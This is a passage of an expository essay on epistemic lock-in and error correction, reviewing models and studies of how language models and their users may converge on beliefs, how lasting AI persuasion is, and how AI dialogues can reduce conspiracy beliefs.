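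Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with larger differences between the methods' success rates. For ten researchers with 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent and above. The advantage grew with smaller batches of trials, because short runs are misleading more often, and shrank with larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny difference, the complete network found the better method 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle found it 100 per cent of the time but took 1,977.

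The result also depends on how people behave. Rosenstock and colleagues cite related models in which well-connected groups do better, either because researchers often try the method they think is worse or because some members are biased and push their own view. They also doubt that withholding data is the right remedy when good data are scarce. Researchers could instead test both methods for longer, or require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory.

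When philosophers argue that real communities can lose a good idea by communicating too well, their favourite example has been research on ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria that cause ulcers. On the usual account, his study was so influential that researchers dropped the bacterial theory for three decades.

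In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested that account against 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. Researchers had apparently already abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier scientists had proposed the wrong bacteria and others had failed to reproduce their findings, while surgery to cut the nerve controlling stomach acid seemed to work well.

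The search covered one database and only work in English, so it may have missed other research. It still removes the best-known historical case, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. They reasonably add that a widely read study reaches more people who might notice its errors, but a wide readership doesn't guarantee correction. Other researchers had already warned about the staining method in a paper that Palmer cited.

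Laboratory evidence gives the models some support. Zollman's 2025 review cites several experiments in which groups searched for the best of many solutions, and limiting what members could see of one another's work sometimes improved the group's result. The effect therefore seems real but narrow. A society should want communication to be as open as possible for questions that are easy to settle by looking, such as whether a wall ten metres wide is visible from orbit. The models are more relevant when the evidence is noisy and people stop collecting it once they have made up their minds.

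### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning behind the test can be set out in steps.

1. A society may hold a false belief without being able to tell that it is false.
2. Lock-in on that belief is soft only if some realistic disturbance would undo it within the period considered.
3. New evidence or dissent undoes a belief only if somebody has a reason to look and finds independent evidence, others hear of it, enough of them judge it correctly, and institutions act.
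4. If a society cannot do one of these things within the period, and has no substitute, then neither evidence nor dissent will undo the belief.
5. So, unless something else undoes the belief, the lock-in is soft only if the society keeps its error-correction capacity.

A belief can be reversible even in a society that can't correct its errors. A new ruler may drop an official doctrine because it bores her or because her rival believed in it, but she might have dropped a true doctrine just as readily. Error-correction capacity is therefore a test of whether people would give up a belief because it is wrong, which is narrower than reversibility in general but more useful to know for most purposes.

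A society may also be able to correct its errors and not do so. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, considers Claire, a character he takes from the philosopher Patrick Bondy. She grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior, though she could learn that no scientific evidence supports this. She is free to change her mind, but propaganda may target her, her social media feed may leave out other voices, and AI systems may show her correlations between skin colour and success that don't establish causes. Coeckelbergh argues that such conditions make it harder for her to use that freedom.

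Claire is invented, so her case can't show how common the problem is. But it does show that the test should cover what people would do with contrary evidence as well as what they are free to do. A country with many people like her would be less able to correct its errors than you would expect from the information available there.

Some corrections make things worse. Palmer meant his study to correct earlier work. He looked at far more stomachs than his predecessors had, and concluded that the bacteria they reported were contamination. Zollman's four researchers took proper account of every result and still gave up the better treatment. No method of criticism can rule this out, so a society needs to be able to reopen the question after a mistaken correction. In Zollman's model nobody can, because nobody is still producing evidence. In medicine somebody eventually did, though anyone who judged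 the matter in the twenty years after 1954 might have mistaken the rejection of bacteria for hard lock-in.

The test is on weaker ground with values. Suppose a society agrees that people owe more to their ancestors than to their descendants. No astronaut can go and look. Critics can still challenge factual beliefs that support the view, or show that people apply it inconsistently, and Popper's voters can remove a government that enforces it too harshly. Once people have done all that, they may still disagree, with no shared idea of what would count as a mistake. The test can then show whether they are still able to change their minds, but not whether doing so would correct anything. (The "error correction" that computers perform on stored data is no help, since it would preserve a goal and not test it.)

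Measuring the capacity to correct errors is also difficult, because the errors that matter most are the ones nobody has found. Researchers can count independent sources, time how long past mistakes lasted, or plant harmless errors and see who notices. Statisticians can also estimate how many errors two checkers both missed. Suppose one proofreader finds 20 mistakes in a book and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second proofreader caught half of the first one's 20, so she probably caught about half of all the mistakes. Since she found 15, the total is probably about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

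The estimate depends on the two proofreaders working independently. If they learned to spell from the same faulty dictionary, they will catch and miss the same mistakes. Suppose all 15 of the second proofreader's finds are also among the first one's 20. The calculation then gives a total of 20 errors with none missed, however many are left in the book. Two institutions that check claims with the same AI model could underestimate their missed errors in the same way.

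## The feedback loop between language models and their users

Someone who consults a language model can read too much into its agreement with her. If the model learned partly from what she and people like her wrote, its answer contains some of her own view, and she may count that as independent support. Qiu and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when everyone does this repeatedly.

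### How the same evidence counts twice

Suppose a hundred people and one AI system are estimating the depth of a lake. In each round, all 101 measure it, each with a random error unrelated to the others' errors.

Each participant holds two estimates. The private estimate is the average of her own measurements, and its *precision* is the number of measurements behind it. The aggregate belief combines her private estimate with what others report, giving more weight to reports with higher stated precision. Participants report only their aggregate beliefs, so nobody can tell how much of a report is new information.

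A *trust matrix*, written W, records how far each participant believes each other one's claimed precision. An entry of 0 means she ignores the report, 0.5 means she counts every measurement it claims as half a measurement, and 1 means she takes it at face value. If p and μ̂ are the precision and value of the private estimates, and q and ν̂ those of the aggregate beliefs, then from one round to the next

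q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

ν̂(t+1) q(t+1) = μ̂(t+1) p(t+1) + W [ν̂(t) q(t)]

The first equation adds up the evidence each participant thinks she has, and the second averages the estimates, weighted by that evidence. In the human–AI version, the AI trusts each person to degree λ1, each person trusts the AI to degree λ2, and people don't talk to one another. λ1 represents how strongly the AI learns from its users' preferences.

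Suppose both kinds of trust are 0.11. Ann measures the lake and reports her belief to the AI, which counts her measurement as 0.11 of a measurement. The AI then reports to all hundred people, and each counts 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121 of Ann's measurement as independent evidence. Even Ann does this, although she already has the original. The hundred shares add up to 1.21, so one measurement looks like 1.21 measurements after one trip round the loop and 6.7 after ten.

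Qiu and colleagues argue that both sides make this error in practice. Developers treat users' preferences as though the AI hadn't influenced them, and users tend to see the AI as an objective third party.

### The threshold

What matters is whether each trip makes the apparent evidence grow or shrink, which depends on the number of people multiplied by the two degrees of trust. With N participants including the AI, the threshold is

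(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

Everyone's belief reaches the truth with probability 1 at or below the threshold, and with probability 0 above it. In simulations exactly at the threshold, beliefs still moved towards the truth, but the participants became overconfident. A round trip takes two rounds, so apparent evidence grows each round by a factor of the square root of the product, which in the lake example is 1.1.

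The theorem as printed contains a slip, because it has the private estimate, μ̂, failing to reach the truth. That cannot happen, since μ̂ is a plain average of more and more independent measurements and uses no information from anyone else. The intended quantity must be the aggregate belief, ν̂, whose error is tracked in the appendix proof.

Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to cross. With 101 participants, trust only has to exceed 0.1 in each direction, meaning that people and the AI discount each other by less than a factor of ten. They add that lock-in is still not automatic in very large groups, because people trust each source less as the group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

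If the AI gives each of the hundred people a trust of 1/100, it averages their reports instead of adding them up. The product is then λ2, and the group locks in only if people trust the AI's claimed precision more than their own. Whether the theorem applies to real chatbots therefore depends on how much more confident, if at all, a model becomes from training on a million similar opinions instead of a hundred.

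### How wrong the shared belief is

The theorem shows that the group never settles on exactly the right depth, but it does not give the size of the error. The calculation below uses the paper's equations with trust set to 0.11, but Qiu and colleagues do not report it themselves.

Early measurements have been through the loop most often, so the first eight rounds end up with more than half the weight in the aggregate belief, however long the loop runs. The belief typically misses the true depth by only about 3 per cent of the typical error of a single measurement. On the same scale, someone who relied only on her own measurements would typically be off by 10 per cent after 100 rounds, and would need about 1,270 rounds to do as well as the locked-in group. If everyone had pooled all 10,100 measurements and counted each once, they would typically be off by 1 per cent.

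The participants' confidence is further from what it should be. After 100 rounds, each person treats the shared belief as if about 830,000 measurements supported it, and after 200 rounds, about 11 billion. New measurements then make almost no difference. This does little harm while the lake stays the same and the errors are random. But if the lake began to dry up, or if the first measurements all came from a faulty sounding line, the group would keep reporting its earlier estimate.

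One public trial could break the farmers' information cascade at any time, but in the feedback loop, the belief becomes harder to change the longer people hold it.

### Whether this lock-in is hard

As long as trust stays fixed above the threshold, ordinary new evidence won't undo the belief. If evidence is the only disturbance on the list, the lock-in is hard. But people might also lose some of their trust in the AI, perhaps after a scandal. The paper's appendix lets trust change, but shows only that lock-in still occurs if trust changes slowly and the product always stays above some number greater than 1. It doesn't cover what happens if trust falls further. The following derivation is also not in the paper and only applies its equations.

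If trust falls to zero, every entry of W becomes 0 and the last term of each equation disappears. In the next round, q equals p and ν̂ equals μ̂, so each person's aggregate belief returns to her private estimate, however long the lock-in lasted. If this happened after only 100 rounds, she would be less accurate for a while, because her own measurements are less informative than the group's early ones. But her estimate would improve from then on, unlike the group's.

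If trust falls only part of the way, recovery is slower. Suppose it drops from 0.11 to 0.09 after T rounds of lock-in. The product falls from 1.21 to 0.81, so the inherited evidence, which had been growing by a factor of 1.1 a round, now shrinks by a factor of 0.9. After *s* more rounds, about 1.1ᵀ × 0.9ˢ of it is left. Setting this equal to 1 gives

s ≈ T × ln 1.1 / ln (1/0.9) ≈ 0.9 T

The recovery therefore takes about nine-tenths as long as the lock-in lasted. This slightly overestimates the recovery time, because people's own measurements keep accumulating and the inherited evidence only has to fall below them. The overestimate grows with the logarithm of T. In a round-by-round calculation, people's own evidence outweighs the inherited belief after about 65 rounds if the lock-in lasted 100, and after about 855 if it lasted 1,000.

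A fall in trust to just below the threshold helps much less. If trust dropped to 0.0995, the formula gives a recovery about 19 times as long as the lock-in. After a thirty-year lock-in, recovery would take more than five centuries, so the lock-in is still hard over any period most people would care about.

Both results hold only if people keep measuring the lake themselves and keep their measurements separate from what the AI told them. In the equations, people do this perfectly, but someone who has absorbed a chatbot's answer may not be able to say what she would have thought without it. If nobody had measured anything, people who lost all trust in the AI would have no estimate to return to.

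The equations also include no mechanism that would lower trust. In the lake example, a person's private estimate is less accurate than the shared belief for more than a thousand rounds, so a gap between them looks like her own error. Qiu and colleagues write that human fact-checking could pull a group away from lock-in, as could abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people.

### Simulated believers

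The equations represent beliefs as numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated a loop in which beliefs are sentences. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and an authority they consult. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views: whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis.

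In each round, the authority read the beliefs of an agent and other agents and chose the existing belief it judged best. The agent then revised its belief according to the level of trust the researchers had assigned. The researchers told the agents that the authority was an expert, although it had no knowledge beyond what GPT-4.1-Nano already contained. Another model, GPT-4.1, placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

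The agents converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began split into two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were tightly clustered around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs. One exchange in the appendix shows double counting. An agent believed that not retiring had been a selfish choice, and it treated the authority's identically worded belief as "confirmation".

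The instructions made convergence on an extreme more likely because they required agents to take an unambiguous stance, avoid calling the matter complex, and state their belief in fewer than ten words. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation shows how opinions converge but not whether anything could shift them afterwards. For that reason, Qiu and colleagues would like future simulations to include evidence. Also, 100 copies of one small model may agree more readily than 100 people would.

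### What people typed to ChatGPT

To study actual users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through an independent website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations whose openings matched those of many others, since most of these probably came from software. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and the researchers arranged them in a tree with specific concepts at the tips and broad ones near the root.

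The researchers measured diversity mainly by taking two concepts at random from users' messages and finding the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. "Baptism" and "confirmation" might share a small branch about church rites, while "baptism" and "tariffs" might share only a very large one. The larger these branches are on average, the more diverse the messages. The measure runs from 0, when every concept is the same, to 1, when they are all unrelated. The researchers focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

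Qiu and colleagues' first hypothesis was that diversity falls over time, and the result was mixed. Among value-laden concepts, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among all concepts, it fell for both. They suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this wouldn't explain the difference on moral and political subjects.

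The second hypothesis was that diversity starts falling faster when a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. They tested this with a *regression kink design*, which fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after, then checks whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Most other influences on what people write, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of user, change smoothly and shouldn't produce a kink. The main measure showed a statistically significant downward kink at all three switches they could examine. With other measures, one of the three was unclear.

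They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users and tested whether each person's own messages became less diverse after a switch, allowing for time, language, length of conversation and other factors. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures, as expected, but statistically significant on only two. The p-value on the main measure was .07, which is weak support because chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7 times in 100.

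In their lay summary for the conference, Qiu and colleagues describe noticeable and sustained drops in variety immediately after new versions came out. They are more cautious in the paper, where they call the drops early-stage evidence and say the cause is not yet certain, because something else that changed at the same time could have produced them.

Even if the switches had a real effect, that would not establish the whole loop. A new version might answer differently in ways that change what people ask next, whether or not anyone trained it on users' opinions. OpenAI may never have trained on these conversations, although Qiu and colleagues reply that ChatGPT's users in general probably wrote similar things. The study also measures the range of subjects in people's messages, not what they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot only about taxes may hold unusual views on other subjects. Qiu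 and colleagues accept that lost diversity is a weaker condition than lock-in, and treat it as an early sign. They suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own users, or that outside researchers build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people and not others.

### An aggregator that updates too quickly

People in the lake example never stop measuring, whereas *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers people who each learn one thing at the start and afterwards only talk. It uses the standard DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around her. Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same belief. The best possible outcome is the simple average of what they all knew at the start, and the paper calls the distance between their final belief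 and this average the *learning gap*.

They then add an AI aggregator. Each round it takes an average of people's current beliefs, m, using fixed training weights, and updates its output, a, by the rule

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

The output changes slowly if ρ is close to 1 and follows current opinion closely if ρ is close to 0. Each person then mixes this output with what she hears from her contacts, weighting the output by how much she relies on the AI.

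Suppose 80 townspeople and 20 villagers want to estimate something, and each person is 90 times as likely to know any given member of their own group as any given member of the other. Ideally, the townspeople's information would have 80 per cent of the influence on the final belief. Without an AI, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives it 94 per cent, because townspeople know more people and so more people hear them.

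The next example adds an AI that gives the townspeople exactly their fair 80 per cent in training. The table shows how much influence the townespeople end up with, again calculated with the paper's formula. "Mostly townspeople" means that townspeople give the AI's output a weight of 0.9 and villagers give it 0.1, and "mostly villagers" means the reverse.

| Who relies on the AI | AI replaces 5 per cent of its output each round | AI replaces 95 per cent each round |
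|---|---|---|
| Mostly townspeople | 76 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Mostly villagers | 85 per cent | 95 per cent |

In both cases, the slow AI comes close to 80 per cent and does better than no AI, while the fast AI does worse than no AI. The fast AI's errors go in opposite directions in the two cases. People who rely less on the AI keep their own group's view, and a fast AI keeps relearning that view from them and passing it to everyone else. A slow AI's output stays close to its first summary, which it made from the original information before people had influenced one another.

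Anyone who knew exactly who relied on the AI could adjust the training weights to compensate, but nobody knows this. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights are better than having no AI across a range of segregation levels and every pattern of reliance. They prove that a range of such weights exists if the AI is slower than a threshold speed, and that essentially none exist if it is faster. Their proof shows that an AI that replaces half or more of its output each round is always too fast.

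Training the AI more heavily on one group's views doesn't reliably improve learning either. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the townspeople's views get more than about 94 per cent of the weight in its training, the AI always makes learning worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more segregated. If the training favours the villagers and people rely on the AI only a little, it improves learning when the groups are moderately segregated but worsens it when they mix freely or hardly at all.

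The theorem sets a demanding standard, since a single bad pattern of reliance is enough to rule out a set of weights. It also assumes strong segregation. With groups of 80 and 20, the range has to include cases where people are more than 80 times as likely to know someone from their own group. (Acemoglu and colleagues chose these limits to simplify the proof and do not regard them as necessary.)

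A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes people learn something only once. Slow updating then does no harm, because the first summary never goes out of date. If new information kept arriving, a slow AI would keep repeating old conclusions, and the best speed would depend on how fast the world changes. The theorem is a good reason to avoid constantly retraining a model on text it has just influenced, but it doesn't justify waiting to retrain it on new measurements.

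The theorem also does not imply that the resulting belief is permanent. People in a DeGroot model do not become more confident over time, so new information that reached them after a hundred rounds would move the consensus as far as if it had arrived after ten. The distorted consensus is therefore soft, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' loop the same delay would leave new evidence with almost no effect.

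### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one AI for everybody with several specialised aggregators, which might be AI systems, local newspapers or professional bodies. Suppose the townspeople know about jobs in the town and the villagers know about the village's water. One local aggregator learns about jobs only from the townspeople, and another learns about water only from the villagers. Both groups hear both aggregators, but each aggregator has more influence on the group it learns from.

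Local aggregators then bring the consensus closer to the truth on both topics than having no aggregator does. If a single global one replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic. The global aggregator uses the same training weights for everything, so more weight on the townspeople improves its answers about jobs and spoils its answers about water. For the groups above, the paper's formulas imply that without any aggregator, the villagers have only 6 per cent of the influence on what everyone believes about their own water. With local aggregators, they could have about 92 per cent even if updating is fast. (This assumes that each group gives its own aggregator a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 0.25.)

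This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Each local aggregator learns only from the group that knows the subject, so someone must already have identified that group. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and others average that zero in as though it were evidence. A townsperson who said she didn't know about the village's water would distort other people's beliefs less.

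A large language model also may not have to behave like the global aggregator, whose defect is that it gives each group the same weight on every topic. A single model could gain some of the same benefit by drawing mainly on villagers for questions about the village, as long as the villagers still wrote down what they knew.

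## How much convergence has been measured and how long it lasts

The loop between language models and their users involves what models write, what people write and what people believe. Researchers have looked for convergence in all three, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. If a hundred students use the same chatbot for an essay on tariffs, it may give them all much the same paragraph, and their essays may come out alike, while the students still disagree about tariffs as much as before. Only beliefs can be locked in, though similar answers and essays may help to bring that about.

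### Similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real users' messages and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

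These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers would look if they expressed different ideas. Two metaphors about time share a subject and a form, even if they compare time to different things. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request also score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains after allowing for the shared request. But neither paper includes people's answers to the same requests, so neither can show that models repeat themselves more than people would.

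Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest compared it to many other things, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Changing the wording of the request reliably produced more variety, so models can evidently still supply rarer ideas, although users have to know to ask for them.

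The kinds of ideas that become rarer may matter more than the number that do. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best way to deal with climate change, collecting 50 answers to each of 64 wordings of the question. They compared models that had only been pre-trained with versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training made renewable energy much more common in the answers, and political change and alternative economic systems rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and reform of landlords' practices became rarer.

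Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in the larger trained models. That figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the change in how often people would see the topic. If the original model mentioned renewable energy in half its answers, multiplying the odds by 44.7 would raise that to 98 per cent, or about twice as many. A starting rate of 10 per cent would rise to 83 per cent. The narrowing also doesn't always go in the same direction. After further training, the open models mentioned nuclear energy less often, but recent commercial models mentioned it much more often.

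None of this shows that models are growing more alike over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier work on the question examined particular models at a single point in time, and that more capable models could become more or less varied.

### Similar writing

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some people received ideas from a language model before writing a short story. Readers rated their stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but the stories also resembled one another more. The average similarity score was 89.96 for people who wrote without AI and 0.87 higher for those offered one AI idea. Because nearly all the stories scored close together, this increase was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, judging by the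 published standard errors.

The effect depends on how people use the AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ideas from AI systems playing a variety of characters. The stories were no more alike than those written without AI. The replication had only 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original, so it can't establish that variety increased, but its margin of error excludes a loss of variety as large as the one in the original experiment.

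Convergence also depends on whether the ideas come from the writer or the AI. In a preregistered experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers who received ideas from an AI produced a narrower collection than those who worked alone, but writers who thought of their own ideas and let an AI polish the wording did not. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which essays by heavy users of AI clustered together, while people who only consulted it wrote essays much closer to those of people without it.

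*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same. For error correction, objections written in the same bland style still count as separate objections, provided that different people thought of them.

Exposure to AI can even widen the range of ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people from over 40 countries example ideas, some from ChatGPT and some from earlier participants, then asked them for their own. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, and their variety grew faster, though individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI examples had no such effect. Perhaps the difference is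 that these participants still had to think of their own idea, whereas a writer who asks a chatbot for a plot can simply use it.

### What remains when the AI is gone

If people's work is similar only while they use a chatbot, taking the chatbot away should restore the variety. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 students. On each of seven days, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and designed new features for a product. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 students had ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. A month later, both groups listed uses for a sponge, again without help.

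On the first day, the two groups' lists of uses had almost the same average similarity, 0.35 and 0.36. While one group had ChatGPT, its lists were more alike than the other group's by 0.09 to 0.16, or 0.13 on average. On the first day without ChatGPT, the gap was 0.03, about three-quarters below that average. A month later it was 0.06, a little under half the average.

Liu and colleagues emphasise the part that remained, which they report as statistically significant. It may be real, but it is small compared with the ordinary differences between tasks. In the group that never used ChatGPT, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the object. Other measures of what remained gave mixed results. The ChatGPT group still had somewhat more repeated strings of characters on both day 7 and day 30, while a measure of how widely the ideas spread showed no difference on day 7 and a clear one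 on day 30. That apparent rise could be a delayed effect, chance, or due to students using ChatGPT on their own in the meantime.

Lists of uses for a sponge aren't beliefs, however. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with a biased AI system made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was considerably stronger than when people interacted with one another. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases in what they learn and partly to how people perceive AI. Because the change is in people's own judgement, it could plausibly outlast their access to the system.

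Researchers in several persuasion experiments have contacted participants again to see whether this happens. The shortest follow-up, at two weeks, is in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), with about 50 people. An index of how far participants' moral judgements moved in the chatbot's direction averaged 0.087 straight after the persuasive conversation and 0.158 at follow-up. The index also rose after a neutral conversation, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two conversations grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. The later result is also fragile, with a p-value of .043 after the researchers removed two outliers.

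In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political statement with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, in most cases close to ten. Compared with a conversation about something non-political, talking to the AI had shifted these people's ratings by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation and by 1.9 points at the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect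 fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The remaining 1.9 points are about 14 per cent of the original effect, with a margin of error from 3 to 26 per cent. If an effect kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, as the one-month figure might suggest, only about 0.01 per cent of it would be left after ten months. The two studies used different models and topics, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. Two or three measurements can't show whether that part eventually disappears.

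These people mostly drifted back to their earlier views. That is some reassurance against the worry that one conversation with a chatbot could permanently change someone's mind, but the effect of a single conversation that corrects a mistaken view might wear off in the same way.

Outside experiments, people keep going back to their chatbots. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, always in the same direction, and 40 per cent of any effect remains after each month. If the effects add up, they level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. Her opinion would then look stable in surveys, perhaps for decades. If she stopped, most of the effect would fade within months, so the lock-in would be soft, provided that she could realistically stop. We therefore can't tell from how long a belief lasts during use whether it would survive without the chatbot.

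### When an AI corrects a false belief

Most of the studies above treat AI as a source of convergence or error, but it can also be the disturbance that undoes an error. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. Some then talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered those reasons with evidence, while others talked with it about an unrelated subject. In the first group, belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the reduction lasted at least two months, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

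Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's description of participant screening did not match its analysis, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues told *Science* that the corrected results agree with the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The journal was evaluating those results when it published the notice. The corrected data, which Costello's team released in September 2026, cover 2,094 people. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not an author, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

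*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the conversations in two experiments with 2,193 people, removing possible causes of the effect one at a time. The standard conversation again reduced belief substantially. The second experiment included a conversation about an unrelated subject to check whether belief would have fallen anyway. The effect persisted when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found that such conversations also reduce belief in theories that people have held for centuries.

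So some beliefs that look immovable are soft, because they persisted for lack of a relevant answer to the believer's own reasons. The AI improves error-correction capacity by helping existing evidence reach people, but it doesn't produce new evidence. Somebody had to investigate the moon landings or the Kennedy assassination first. The 2026 experiments measured belief right after the conversation, so the two-month result from 2024 remains the main evidence that the correction lasts.

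This correction may have lasted better than persuasion about policy because a factual claim is harder to take up again, once someone has seen it refuted, than a political attitude. It may also have lasted because much of what people later read or hear agrees with it. If the second explanation is right, the result gives less reason to expect a lasting correction of a false belief that nearly everyone shares, because people would keep hearing the error repeated.

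Persuading people with evidence may also work for falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims an AI or a person made predicted how persuasive they were, and that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. An AI that supplies good evidence can help a society correct itself, but the people it persuades may not be able to tell whether the evidence is good.

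### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Ten months is one thirty-sixth of the thirty-year period used earlier to judge hard cases, and most of the follow-ups lasted between two weeks and two months. They can show that an effect outlasts a conversation, but not that it is permanent. Projecting an effect over three decades from two measurements would be guesswork.

A belief can be very common without being hard to reverse, so more data on similarity wouldn't show whether a belief is hard to reverse. Data on how opinion responds to a disturbance, especially how quickly it returns to its usual level, would be more useful.

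Some kinds of irreversible change have a warning sign, which scientists call *critical slowing down*. As someone tilts the tray, the side of the marble's dip becomes less steep, so a marble nudged up that side rolls back more and more slowly. At the angle where the dip disappears, the marble doesn't roll back at all.

Suppose a rumour moves public opinion away from its usual level, and a fraction *a* of the gap remains after each week. The gap then halves every ln 2 / ln (1/*a*) weeks, which is one week if *a* is 0.5, about 6.6 weeks if *a* is 0.9, and about 69 weeks if *a* is 0.99. If *a* is 1, the gap never shrinks.

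Ordinary surveys could reveal slowing recovery without an experiment. If unrelated events of typical size σ move opinion a little every week, and a fraction *a* of each shift remains a week later, opinion's typical distance from its usual level is σ / √(1 − *a*²). This distance is 1.2σ when *a* is 0.5 and 7.1σ when *a* is 0.99. As recovery slows, opinion therefore varies more widely, and each week's result looks more like the last one.

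Slow recovery is a warning about the state a society is still in. A society that is losing its ability to correct errors would take longer to recover from each false rumour. Once it had locked in on a false belief, the pattern could reverse, with doubts disappearing quickly and opinion returning to the error after every challenge. Slow recovery can also have a more ordinary explanation, such as a subject that people rarely think about, and a sudden shock can push a society into lock-in without any slowing first.

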